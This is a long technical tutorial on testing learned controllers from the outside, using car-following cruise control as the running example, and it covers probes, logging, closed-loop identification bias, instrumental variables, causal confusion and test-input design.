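# Characterising a learned controller from the outside: probing, logging, inference and the limits of trust

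## What a black-box tester can see and ask

A controller is the part of a machine that turns observations into actions. A car's controller might turn a radar reading into a braking command, and a chemical plant's might turn a temperature reading into a valve setting. Engineers can write this mapping by hand, as equations and rules. In a learned controller, a training algorithm instead adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's actions score well against recorded examples or in a simulator. Machine-learning papers usually call the resulting mapping a policy. Because nobody wrote the policy down, anyone who needs to know what it does in a given case has to find out by experiment.

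In control engineering, the plant is whatever the controller acts on, such as a boiler, a car and the traffic around it, or a simulation of either. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each action changes the plant, which then supplies the next observation. If a car brakes a little late, the gap ahead is smaller a moment later, and the car's next action depends on that gap. This feedback makes a controller harder to study than, say, an image classifier. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, points out that successive observations in a closed loop are not independent samples, and that two controllers whose actions differ slightly drift into different situations, where they are even harder to compare.

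### When the inside is out of reach

A controller is a black box to a tester who can observe its inputs and outputs but not its code, its weights (the trained parameters of the network) or its internal state. Access is often restricted for commercial reasons. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, studied seven 2018 cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle ahead. They treated the manufacturers' software as a black box, fitted the cars with GPS receivers and recorded over 1,200 miles of driving. The method is the same whether or not the software contains anything learned. In other cases the controller runs on the vendor's server, and the tester can only send it observations and receive actions.

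Freely available weights can still be of little help. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. According to the survey, analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. Black-box methods cope better with size because they need no internal model and only pass inputs to the system and observe its outputs (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024). However, many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so experiments from outside can establish what a controller does but usually not how it does it.

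The problem is older than neural networks. System identification, a field within control engineering, covers how to build mathematical models of dynamic systems from measured data, including how to choose inputs that make the data informative. In 1956 Edward Moore posed a more abstract version of the problem in his thought experiments on sequential machines. He asked what an experimenter can conclude about a machine with finitely many internal states by feeding it symbols and reading its outputs.

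### A car that follows another car

Car following is a convenient example because the task is simple to state but still contains most of the difficulties. In *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019) trained a neural network to follow a leading vehicle in a single lane, using 2,000 stretches of recorded driving from Shanghai. Every tenth of a second, the network receives the gap to the leader, its own car's speed, and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s².

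A tester who cannot open such a controller might try to imitate it with a surrogate model, a simpler model that she fits to the recorded behaviour. One candidate is a linear equation that traffic researchers commonly use for cruise control:

dv/dt = k1(s − η − h·v) + k2·Δv

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| s | gap from the follower's front to the leader's rear | m |
| v | the follower's own speed | m/s |
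| Δv | leader's speed minus own speed; negative when the follower is closing in | m/s |
| η | standstill gap: the gap the controller keeps when both cars have stopped | m |
| h | time gap: the extra distance it keeps per unit of speed | s |
| k1 | strength of the response to an error in the gap | 1/s² |
| k2 | strength of the response to a difference in speed | 1/s |

Published papers use different symbols. Gunter and colleagues write t_h for the time gap and τ for a sensor delay, which the equation above omits. *Identifiability of car-following dynamics* (Wang, Delle Monache and Work, 2021) uses τ for the time gap and omits the standstill gap.

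The term η + h·v is the gap the controller aims for at its present speed. If the actual gap is larger, the first part of the equation is positive and increases the acceleration. If the leader is slower, the second part is negative and reduces it. In one illustration, Gunter and colleagues set η = 10 m, h = 1.5 s, k1 = 0.2 and k2 = 0.2. At 20 m/s the target gap is then 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 m. If the actual gap is 45 m and the leader is travelling at 18 m/s, the gap is 5 m too large, which adds 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 m/s², and the follower is closing at 2 m/s, which subtracts 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 m/s². The car therefore accelerates mildly, at 0.6 m/s².

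To close the loop, Zhu and colleagues used a very simple plant, in which speed changes by acceleration times the time step and the gap changes by the average speed difference times the time step. After a tenth of a second, the follower's speed is 20.06 m/s and the gap is about 44.8 m, and the equation now gives about 0.53 m/s². The first action produced these new observations, rather than the tester choosing them.

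An equation this simple cannot match the network everywhere. With the same illustrative values and equal speeds, it gives an acceleration of 3 m/s², the network's upper limit, when the gap is 15 m larger than the target. At 20 m/s and a gap of 120 m, it gives 16 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach. The equation may still describe ordinary following at moderate gaps well, and a tester who uses it should state the conditions under which she has checked it.

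### What the tester chooses and what she records

A probe is an input, or a sequence of inputs, that the tester chooses to see how the controller responds. Which inputs she can choose depends on where she has access. With a direct connection to the controller, she can feed it any values of s, v and Δv. On the road, she controls only the leader. Gunter and colleagues varied the leader's speed with the buttons of its own cruise control, for instance alternating between 55 and 49 mph and holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. The gap and the follower's speed then depended on how the follower responded.

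The log is the time-stamped record of what the controller received and what it did. Both can be hard to obtain. A GPS receiver measures the cars' actual positions, which may differ from what the controller's sensors reported. *Estimating adaptive cruise control model parameters from on-board radar units* (Wang, 2019) got closer to the controller's inputs by reading speed, gap and relative speed from the factory-installed radar over the car's internal data network.

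Even an accurate log may not contain enough information to determine a controller's parameters. If the leader holds one speed for an hour, the follower settles at a gap of η + h·v and stays there, with zero acceleration whatever the values of k1 and k2. Such a log lacks excitation, meaning enough variation in the inputs to make each part of the response visible. Parameters are identifiable if the available data can single out one set of values. Wang and colleagues warn that a close fit does not establish identifiability, since quite different values may fit equally well.

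Inputs are also either legitimate or illegitimate. A controller's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. An input is legitimate if both the interface specification and the operating domain allow it, such as a leader that slows from 55 to 49 mph on a dry motorway. It is illegitimate if either rules it out, because it is malformed, out of range, physically impossible, contradictory or unauthorised, such as a reported gap of −5 m. The boundary varies by product, so testers have to get it from the product's documentation. In the study by Gunter and colleagues, four of the seven cars had a minimum cruise-control speed of 25 mph, while the other three could brake to a complete stop. Following a leader at 15 mph is therefore a legitimate test of those three cars but outside the operating domain of the other four.

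### Memoryless, frozen and adaptive controllers

Suppose the tester sends the same observation twice, a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s with no speed difference, and the controller accelerates the first time and brakes the second. How she should interpret the difference depends on the kind of controller she is testing.

A memoryless controller uses only the current observation, so the same s, v and Δv always give the same acceleration or, if the controller is random, the same probabilities of each acceleration. The tester can therefore send probes in any order. If the same s, v and Δv give different accelerations, that points to randomness or to an input she has failed to log.

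A frozen controller with memory has fixed parameters but retains information from earlier observations within a run. Recurrent neural networks, which feed part of their internal state back in at each step, work this way, and researchers have used them for car following. A simple delay can also mislead a tester. The most accurate version that Zhu and colleagues trained allows for a reaction delay of one second, so a tester who pairs each of its actions with the observation logged at the same instant would wrongly find it inconsistent. She needs to test such a controller with whole sequences of observations and return it to a known starting state between probes.

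An adaptive controller's parameters keep changing with experience, including the experience of being tested. Clearing its memory does not undo what it learned from the last probe. Zhu and colleagues intend their framework to be used this way. The car collects data while its owner drives, and training on those data adapts the network to that driver. If the manufacturer stopped the updates, the same network would be frozen. One session with the car may well not reveal whether the network is still being updated, so this is a question for the vendor before testing starts.

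### Four questions that need different evidence

A tester may want to predict what the controller will do in a given situation. The evidence for such a prediction is a log that covers similar situations, usually condensed into a surrogate model. The surrogate is judged by its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the controller's on a stated set of inputs. Bewley observes that fidelity in the situations the controller itself reaches can differ from fidelity in those the surrogate reaches when it is in control, and from fidelity in a few situations chosen as important.

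A tester can ask whether the controller ever breaks a requirement. This needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether a logged response is acceptable, such as "the gap never falls below 2 m". One counterexample proves that the controller can break the requirement, and Corso and colleagues call the search for one falsification. Let x be a sequence of disturbances (here, the leader's speed over time), f(x) the resulting behaviour of controller and plant together, and ψ the set of behaviours that meet the requirement. The task is to find any x for which f(x) lies outside ψ. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the controller always meets the requirement, since the number of possible sequences is enormous.

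The requirement may concern a line of cars, whose behaviour a test of a single follower can't show directly. Gunter and colleagues studied whether a line of cars with the same cruise control damps a small disturbance or amplifies it. They fitted a delayed version of the equation above to each of the seven car models, and every fitted version amplified the disturbance. Because a fitted equation only approximates the real car, they also tested seven identical cars behind a leader on the road. A slowdown of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph further back, at which point the last car's cruise control disengaged.

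High fidelity alone does not make a surrogate reliable for studying a controller's failures. Bewley describes an experiment in which researchers imitated car-driving controllers with decision trees, chains of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen data, but when the trees drove, medium-sized ones were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes as the largest. A tester who estimated the original controllers' crash rate by letting one of the largest trees drive could therefore have been badly wrong.

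How often does it fail? A rate needs something that a counterexample does not, namely a probability for each situation. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected share of violations when disturbances occur with the frequencies of the real environment:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

The bracket equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a controller hits the leader only when the leader brakes harder than 7 m/s². It fails on every run of a track test that includes such braking but hardly ever in light traffic, and both failure rates are correct for their conditions. A failure rate therefore means very little without a description of the traffic behind it. Search results cannot replace a failure rate either, because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box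 Autonomous Systems* notes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method which maps the distribution of failures will also find individual failures, including the most likely one.

The last question is what the controller's objective is. This can mean the objective that training rewarded or the one that the behaviour tends to serve, and the two can differ. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their network for reproducing human driving, but on validation data its spacing still differed from the human record by 18% and its speed by 5%. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes learned cruise controllers designed instead to smooth out stop-and-go waves and so save energy across the traffic. On a quiet road, either kind of controller would keep a sensible distance behind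 the car in front.

Fitting the equation more precisely would not necessarily tell the candidate objectives apart. Suppose the tester finds a time gap h of 1.5 s. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) reports that human drivers keep roughly 1 to 3 s and that ISO 15622, the industry standard for adaptive cruise control, recommends a constant time gap. The result therefore fits both a controller that copies people and one that follows the standard. The tester needs situations in which the candidate objectives call for different actions. A leader caught in a stop-and-go wave is probably one. A controller that copies people should brake and accelerate much as they do, while one that damps waves should let the gap grow and shrink so that its own speed varies less. But a controller built for passenger comfort might do the same, and the tester will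 notice this only if she thought to include comfort among the objectives.

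## Building the test rig and keeping the log

A test rig consists of the controller, whatever supplies its observations, whatever carries out its actions, and the equipment that records those observations and actions. The tester first decides which parts of the system will be real and which she will simulate or leave out. This choice determines what her results describe. If she tests a whole car whose emergency braking can override the learned controller, she characterises the two together, and a hard stop in the log may be due to the emergency braking alone.

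### Where to cut the system

| Rig | What is real | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Component alone | The controller software, on any computer | Sensor errors, delays, the limits of engine and brakes, other software that can override the action |
| Full simulation | The controller software; a simulator computes the plant and the sensor readings | Differences between the simulated and the real plant, and often the timing of the production computer |
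| Hardware in the loop | The production computer and its connections, attached to a plant simulated in real time | Errors in the simulated plant and sensor signals |
| Real machine | Everything | Signals the tester cannot tap, and situations too rare or dangerous to stage |

The usual worry about the two simulated rigs is that a controller may behave differently with a simulated plant than with the real one, a problem known as the simulator-to-reality gap. In the simple plant that Zhu and colleagues used, every command takes effect at once, whereas real brakes take a moment to respond. With a half-second delay, a car closing on its leader at 5 m/s gets 2.5 m closer before it starts to slow. A controller with little safety margin may therefore be safe only in the simulator.

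When the simulator and the real machine behave differently, the tester can use a log from the real machine to find out whether the simulated plant or the simulator's copy of the controller is responsible. She feeds the recorded actions to the simulated plant and compares the resulting speeds and gaps with the recorded ones. She does this over short stretches, because small speed errors add up in the gap. If the results differ, the plant model is wrong. She also feeds the recorded observations to the simulator's copy of the controller. If its actions differ from the recorded ones, the two rigs probably run different software or settings, or start from different memory.

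Average errors can hide a gap of this kind. Wang fitted the car-following equation to 15 minutes of motorway driving by a 2019 SUV, and the best of three fits reproduced the car's speed with an average error of 0.24 m/s and its distance to the car ahead with an average error of 2.0 m. None of the three fits captured an acceleration about six minutes into the drive. No other car cut in during the drive and the cruise control never switched off, so the log provides no basis for simulating either event.

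### Replaying observations or closing the loop

A tester who has only the controller can replay recorded observations to it. In this open-loop test, the tester logs the controller's actions, but they don't affect the observations that follow. Replay takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so it is a good way to compare two software versions. A closed-loop test also needs a plant, real or simulated.

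Replay can make an error look worse than it is. Suppose a controller follows the linear equation with k1 = 0.2 but always adds an extra 0.1 m/s². In replay, the excess persists. In closed loop, the car creeps forward until the gap is 0.5 m below its target, where the response to the gap cancels the excess (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1).

Replay can also make a controller look better than it is, which is more dangerous. If a human driver always braked in good time in the recording, the gap never became short, so replay cannot show what the controller does at a short gap caused by its own late braking. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers that have a low error on recorded data but perform poorly once they are in charge. Replay is also a problem for a controller that remembers its own last action. The recorded car did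 not obey that action, so the controller receives a combination of inputs that may never occur in service.

A tester who can use both replay and a closed loop should use replay to study the controller's individual responses and the closed loop to study their consequences. A drawback of the closed loop is that she no longer chooses the observations.

### Resetting, and checking the reset

A reset must return the plant to its starting state, with the car travelling at 20 m/s and a gap of 40 m. It must also restore what is less visible, including the controller's memory, the simulator's clock and random-number generator, and any queued messages. Restarting all the software from a saved copy is the most thorough method. On a real car, switching the ignition off and on may clear some memory but leave the rest, such as stored driver preferences.

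To check a reset, the tester needs a reference probe, a short fixed sequence whose response she already knows. She runs something very different, perhaps several minutes of stop-and-go traffic, then resets and runs the reference probe again. If the response has changed by more than its usual scatter, something survived the reset. An unchanged response is weaker evidence that the reset works, because another kind of run might have left a trace, so she should repeat the check with different runs before the reset.

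If the controller cannot be reset, a run-in can sometimes replace the reset. In a simulation, *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) applied the same 127-sample signal several times and analysed only the last repetition, after the effects of the starting state had died away. This works for a controller whose memory fades, but not for one that counts events or stays in a new mode after entering it.

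### Telling randomness from hidden memory

In a simulation, runs with the same reset, inputs and random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) should produce identical actions. If they do not, something the tester does not control is varying, such as the order in which parallel computations finish. Once she can reproduce a run, she changes one thing at a time. Changing only the seed shows whether the actions depend on randomness, and changing only the history before a probe shows whether the controller has memory.

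Suppose she probes a car-following controller with a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s and no speed difference, 20 times after a steady stretch and 20 times just after the leader has braked hard. She uses a new seed each time and does not reset the controller between the history and the probe. The accelerations average −0.3 m/s² after the steady stretch and −0.8 m/s² after the braking. Within each group, randomness scatters them with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². The difference of 0.5 m/s² between the averages is about eight times its standard error, 0.2 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.06 m/s², so the controller almost certainly retained a trace of the braking. Without a record of the histories, she would have seen 40 different responses to the same observation and might have attributed all the variation to randomness. She should also shuffle the order of the runs, so that a slow drift in an adaptive controller does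 not look like an effect of history.

Repeated runs can also help show which steps are essential when an AI agent operates a computer through its screen. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, record the agent's screenshots, clicks and keystrokes over 2 to 10 successful runs. Their method treats a step that appears in every run as essential, and one that appears in only some, such as a loading screen that depends on timing, as optional. In a small artificial test that they call preliminary, the method learned from three successful runs and then separated 14 failing runs from 11 passing ones without error. With only three runs, though, it could mistake an optional screen for an essential one, because a screen that appears in nine runs out of ten has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of appearing in all three.

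### What the log has to contain

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Observation as the controller received it | Sensor and transmission errors look like errors of the controller |
| Action as commanded and, separately, as carried out | The limits of the brakes look like the controller's choices |
| Time at which each observation arrived and each action left | Delay looks like inconsistency and distorts fitted parameters |
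| Missing outputs | Crashes and time-outs disappear, and the controller looks better than it is |
| Software version | Runs from before and after an update look like one controller |
| Random seed | The tester cannot repeat a run exactly |
| Settings | Two following-distance settings look like one erratic controller |
| State of the plant | The tester cannot tell whether a failure began in the controller or in the plant |

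Even with good instruments, it matters whether the log records what the controller received or what the tester sent or measured independently. Wang compared the SUV's radar with GPS and found differences with standard deviations of 0.70 m in the gap and 0.20 m/s in relative speed. Such errors bias a fit as well as adding scatter. If the gap varied with a standard deviation of 2 m and the log added independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7 m, a regression of acceleration on the gap alone would understate the response by about 11%, because 2² / (2² + 0.7²) = 0.89.

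Actions are often harder to obtain than observations. Cruise-control cars report an estimated acceleration on their internal network, but Wang used speed and left the reported acceleration to future work. Calculating acceleration from speed magnifies measurement errors. With independent errors of 0.1 m/s in readings a tenth of a second apart, the calculated acceleration is off by about 1.4 m/s², which is larger than many accelerations in ordinary following.

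The simplest way to keep actions and observations aligned in the log is to timestamp every record from a single clock. If the gap is shrinking by 2 m/s and the log pairs each action with an observation taken one second too late, the logged gap is wrong by 2 m. With k1 = 0.2, the equation then predicts an acceleration that is wrong by 0.4 m/s².

Each step where the controller produces no output needs its own row in the log. Suppose a controller fails to answer in time on 2% of steps, mostly in dense traffic, and the car then repeats the last command. Dropping those steps from the log would hide the failures, and recording only the repeated command would make it look like the controller's output for that step.

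A log that shows every failure may still not show what caused it. Besides detecting failures, Sharma and colleagues tried to determine whether the agent or the software it was operating had caused each one. They correctly classified only 1 of 3 agent errors and 8 of 11 software faults. Logging the plant's own state, in this case the software's error messages and internal condition, would probably help identify the cause.

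UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that makes a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, among other events. These entries help investigators establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they do not include the stream of observations and commanded actions that a tester needs to model the controller.

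### Why logs of normal operation mislead

Many logs come from machines in normal operation. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) points out that factories, transport systems and heating systems often record data continuously, but switching off their controllers for an experiment would cost too much. A tester may therefore have months of data that include no probes.

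Take a cruise control on an empty road. Let y be the amount by which the car exceeds its set speed and u the controller's adjustment to the engine's drive. Slopes and wind disturb the speed by v, and w is an influence on the action that the log omits, such as the driver's foot on the accelerator. Ignoring delays, and scaling the units so that G and K are plain numbers:

y = G·u + v

u = −K·y + w

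G is the plant's response to the action, and −K is the controller's response to the observation, which is what the tester wants. Solving the two equations together gives:

y = (G·w + v) / (1 + G·K)

u = (w − K·v) / (1 + G·K)

If she regresses u on y, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of y. For independent v and w this is:

slope = (G·var(w) − K·var(v)) / (G²·var(w) + var(v))

With G = 1, K = 0.5 and equal variances, the slope is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 1) = +0.25, although the true response is −0.5. The tester would conclude that the controller increases the drive when the car is too fast, when it actually reduces it. The slope is wrong because the driver's foot raises the drive, which raises the speed, so high drive and high speed occur together. A longer log reduces the random error in the slope but does not remove this bias.

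If nothing unlogged influences the action, var(w) = 0 and the fitted slope is −K, which is correct. If instead there is no sloping ground or wind, the fitted slope is 1/G, which describes the plant and contains no information about the controller.

Control engineers have this problem in reverse, because they usually want to model the plant. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) showed that some common methods, applied directly to closed-loop data, return the inverse of the feedback instead of the plant. *Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a metal-casting plant where this happened. A valve regulated the height of molten metal in a mould, and the company fitted models to data from normal operation. Controllers designed with those models worked very badly, because the estimates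 were close to the negative inverse of the existing controller. Engineers later added a known test signal to the valve command at a few frequencies. Using only the data at those frequencies, they obtained a model close to the theoretical one.

A tester who builds a simulator from logs can have the same problem. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, gives an example in which a closed-loop log cannot determine the plant's parameters. Suppose the next y is 0.9 times the present y plus 0.5·u plus noise, with u = −0.4·y. Since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the log fits equally well if the next y is 0.7 times the present y plus noise and the action has no effect. The tester can distinguish the two models by running part of the experiment with different feedback, such as u = −0.8·y. The true factor then falls to 0.5, while the false model still predicts 0.7.

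### Recovering the response with a known probe

To recover −K in the cruise-control example, the tester adds a known signal r on the plant side, so that y = G·u + v + r. On a hardware-in-the-loop rig, she can add r to the simulated speed. She chooses r at random, so it is unrelated to v and w. The controller responds to r only through y, and therefore:

cov(r, u) / cov(r, y) = −K

With G = 1, K = 0.5 and a probe of variance 1, the two covariances are −1/3 and 2/3, and their ratio is −0.5, as it should be. Statisticians call r an instrumental variable. In *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*, Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh (2026) use one to identify a plant without knowing its controller. They add their signal to the action, which is the right place for identifying a plant. In the cruise-control example, adding the probe there would make the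 same ratio equal 1/G, or +1, so the tester would learn about the car instead of the controller.

Ordinary regression remains biased even after the tester adds a probe. If r has ten times the variance of v and w, the slope is −0.375, and if it has a hundred times their variance, the slope is −0.485. The instrumental estimate doesn't have this bias in a long log, but it has a random error of roughly (1 + G·K)·sd(w) / (sd(r)·√N) for N independent samples. When r and w have equal standard deviations, this error is 0.15 after 100 samples and 0.015 after 10,000. Strong feedback increases the error because it suppresses the probe's effect on y. Al-Tawaha and colleagues similarly warn that a controller can keep a plant stable and still make the instrument weak, so that the tester needs more data.

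Time stamps can also help remove the bias, because an action in a real loop cannot influence the observation that prompted it. If w were unrelated from one moment to the next, pairing each action with that earlier observation would be enough. But a driver's foot stays on the accelerator for seconds, and its earlier pressure has already changed the speed, so the tester also has to model how w varies over time. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* gives an example in which the plant is the target. With 10,000 samples, a plant model of the correct order was still biased under a simplified noise model but became accurate with a suitable one. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also warns that methods which ignore the feedback can need a correct noise model.

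Gustavsson and colleagues found that collecting data in closed loop need not reduce accuracy, and that the best experiment may even require feedback. Ljung's *System Identification* and Söderström and Stoica's book of the same title are standard textbooks that cover the subject at length.

### Causal confusion in learned controllers

A learned controller can acquire the same fault during training. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it may never brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the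 hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light, much as w affects both the action and the speed in the cruise-control example.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving the network more information can make it perform worse. With the dashboard out of view, it would have had to rely on the road. In their setting the data already include everything the expert saw, and what is missing is which of those inputs caused the expert's actions. A complete log therefore does not cure the problem. They resolve it with targeted interventions, either by letting the controller act or by asking the expert. Pfrommer and colleagues instead vary the starting state of the system to identify inputs that the network should ignore, and tested the idea on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm.

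The problem persists in larger models. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examines the role of diversity and fragmentation in training data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze to reduce causal confusion, and *PerturBot* (2026) trains with perturbations to break shortcuts in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

A tester looking for this fault should change the light while keeping the road the same, and then show a hazard with the light off. Replay is unreliable here because the recorded light comes on whenever the expert brakes, so the network will appear to brake correctly.

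Her own surrogate needs the same check if its inputs include the controller's previous action. At ten steps per second the acceleration barely changes from one step to the next, so a surrogate that just repeats the last action will score well on the log. If it were controlling a car at constant speed, it would keep the acceleration at zero even when the leader braked.

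## Choosing legitimate inputs

A tester uses legitimate inputs either to describe how the controller behaves or to find cases in which it fails. To describe its behaviour, she spreads her probes evenly across the operating domain. To find failures, she uses the result of each run to make the next one more dangerous. A log made for one purpose is usually poor for the other, because evenly spread probes seldom hit a rare failure, while a search for failures makes most of its runs in a small part of the domain.

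### Turning the operating domain into numbers

The tester starts by listing the quantities that define the operating domain, with a range for each. For motorway car following, the list might contain the two cars' starting speeds (15 to 35 m/s), the starting gap (20 to 100 m) and how hard the leader brakes (up to 8 m/s²).

The leader's speed over a whole run is a curve, so describing it takes several numbers. A common method is to set the curve's value at a few evenly spaced moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) does this for a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake describe a 50-second drive, so each test input is a list of ten numbers. The throttle points are about 8 seconds apart, so no input in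 this scheme can represent a one-second tap of the pedal, and testing within the scheme will miss any failure that requires one.

Ranges alone can let in situations that no controller could handle. A car travelling at 35 m/s might start 20 m behind a leader at 15 m/s. All three values are in range, but even braking at 8 m/s², the car would gain 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m on the leader before matching its speed. The tester can exclude such cases with a formula when there are only three numbers. In Kang, You and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, each test in the driving simulator CARLA has 66 numbers, covering the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles, and no simple formula separates the feasible ones. The researchers instead gave every failing input to a second, independently trained controller and counted the failure only if the second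 controller completed the task. This check is conservative because it also discards genuine failures that both controllers share.

### Sweeps, steps and oscillations

In a one-factor sweep, the tester changes one quantity in small steps and holds the others constant. For example, a controller might follow the illustrative equation (k1 = k2 = 0.2, h = 1.5 s, η = 10 m) but limit its output to ±3 m/s². With a direct connection, the tester might fix both speeds at 20 m/s and raise the gap from 10 to 100 m. The acceleration stays at −3 m/s² up to a gap of 25 m, then rises by 0.2 m/s² per metre until it levels off at 3 m/s² from 55 m. This sweep gives her the slope and both limits. With little extra effort, she can check for memory by repeating the sweep from 100 m down to 10 m without a reset, because memory would probably make the two curves differ.

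If the output jumps between two values, such as emergency braking on or off, she can locate the jump by bisection. She tests the midpoint between an input on each side of the jump, then the midpoint of the half that still contains it, and so on. Rathore (2025), in *BlackBoxToBlueprint*, automated the search for jumps with a reinforcement-learning agent, which earned a reward whenever a small change to a program's input changed the output. A decision tree then summarised where the changes occurred. For a toy program with a threshold at 5.0, the tree split the inputs at values from 4.89 to 4.96. For a two-input program whose output changes at zero, some splits were off by more than 1. Training took 20,000 steps per program, whereas 11 bisections would locate the threshold at 5.0 to within 0.01. Learned exploration might be worth the extra steps on controllers with dozens of inputs, but Rathore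 tested only toy programs with one or two.

On the road, the tester has to probe the follower by varying how the leader drives. The simplest manoeuvre is a step, in which the leader changes speed quickly and then holds the new speed until the follower settles. From the log, she can measure how long the follower takes to react, how fast it closes the speed difference, whether it overshoots, and at what gap it settles. She should use steps both up and down, because a car brakes and accelerates by different means, and vary their size. If doubling the step doubles the response at every moment, a linear equation may be adequate over that range.

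An oscillation tests the response at one chosen frequency. If the leader's speed rises and falls smoothly with angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period), a follower that obeys the linear equation ends up oscillating at the same frequency. The size of its speed swings relative to the leader's is:

ratio = √[ (k1² + k2²·ω²) / ((k1 − ω²)² + (k1·h + k2)²·ω²) ]

With the illustrative values, the ratio is 0.28 for a period of 6 seconds, 1.12 for 21 seconds and 1.03 for a minute. A tester who tried only the 6-second oscillation would conclude that the controller damps disturbances, although it amplifies slower ones. She therefore needs to test several periods, including long ones that take many minutes of driving.

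### Covering combinations

One-factor sweeps miss interactions. A controller might ignore the speed difference whenever the gap exceeds 60 m, in which case a sweep of the speed difference at 80 m would show no response at all. Testing every combination solves this but quickly becomes expensive, since four factors with three levels each already have 81 combinations. A pairwise design is a cheaper compromise, in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. For four factors with three levels, nine runs are enough:

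| Speed (m/s) | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Road | Distance setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | dry | short |
| 15 | 4 | damp | medium |
| 15 | 6 | wet | long |
| 25 | 2 | damp | long |
| 25 | 4 | wet | short |
| 25 | 6 | dry | medium |
| 35 | 2 | wet | medium |
| 35 | 4 | dry | long |
| 35 | 6 | damp | short |

These runs would expose any fault that depends on two factors at these levels, provided that the fault appears whenever the two levels occur together. They cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of any three factors. Hard braking at 35 m/s on a wet road is missing, so a tester who thinks that combination is dangerous has to add it by hand.

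Three levels describe a continuous quantity such as the gap only crudely, so a space-filling design uses many different values instead. In a Latin hypercube, one common type, a tester with 50 runs divides each factor's range into 50 slices and uses each slice exactly once. The runs then include 50 different gaps and 50 different speeds, whereas a 7-by-7 grid would include only seven of each. This design is better than a grid at revealing a response that depends mainly on one or two factors, though it still leaves most of a large domain empty.

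A tester with a fast simulator can map a two-dimensional domain almost completely. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) did this for a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, varying only the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start. They ran 4 million evenly spaced combinations and found that the controller failed in about 0.5% of them, with the failures concentrated in certain regions. The same number of runs would allow between four and five values of each quantity in a ten-number input, and fewer than two in CARLA's 66-number input. Testers therefore cannot rely on even spacing for inputs of that size and have to decide which quantities matter.

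### Inputs that hide a parameter

Even when the leader's manoeuvres are widely spread, a tester may not be able to infer every parameter from the log. If the leader holds a constant speed v and the follower has settled, the tester cannot infer k1 or k2, and can infer only the sum η + h·v rather than η and h separately. Data from a second steady speed separates η from h. Varying the leader's speed usually makes it possible to infer k1 and k2 as well, with an exception that a tester could easily overlook.

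Let e be the gap error, the difference between the actual gap and the target gap, so that e = s − η − h·v. The car-following equation becomes dv/dt = k1·e + k2·Δv, and the gap changes at the rate Δv. The gap error then develops as follows:

de/dt = Δv − h·dv/dt

de/dt = (1 − h·k2)·Δv − h·k1·e

if k2 = 1/h, then e(t) = e(0)·exp(−h·k1·t)

When k2 = 1/h, the second line does not depend on the leader's behaviour. A gap error that starts at zero then stays at zero, so k1·e is always zero and the follower's acceleration is just k2·Δv. The tester could have the leader brake, accelerate and oscillate for hours without learning anything about k1. Starting the two cars at different speeds would not help either if the follower's initial gap is right for its own speed.

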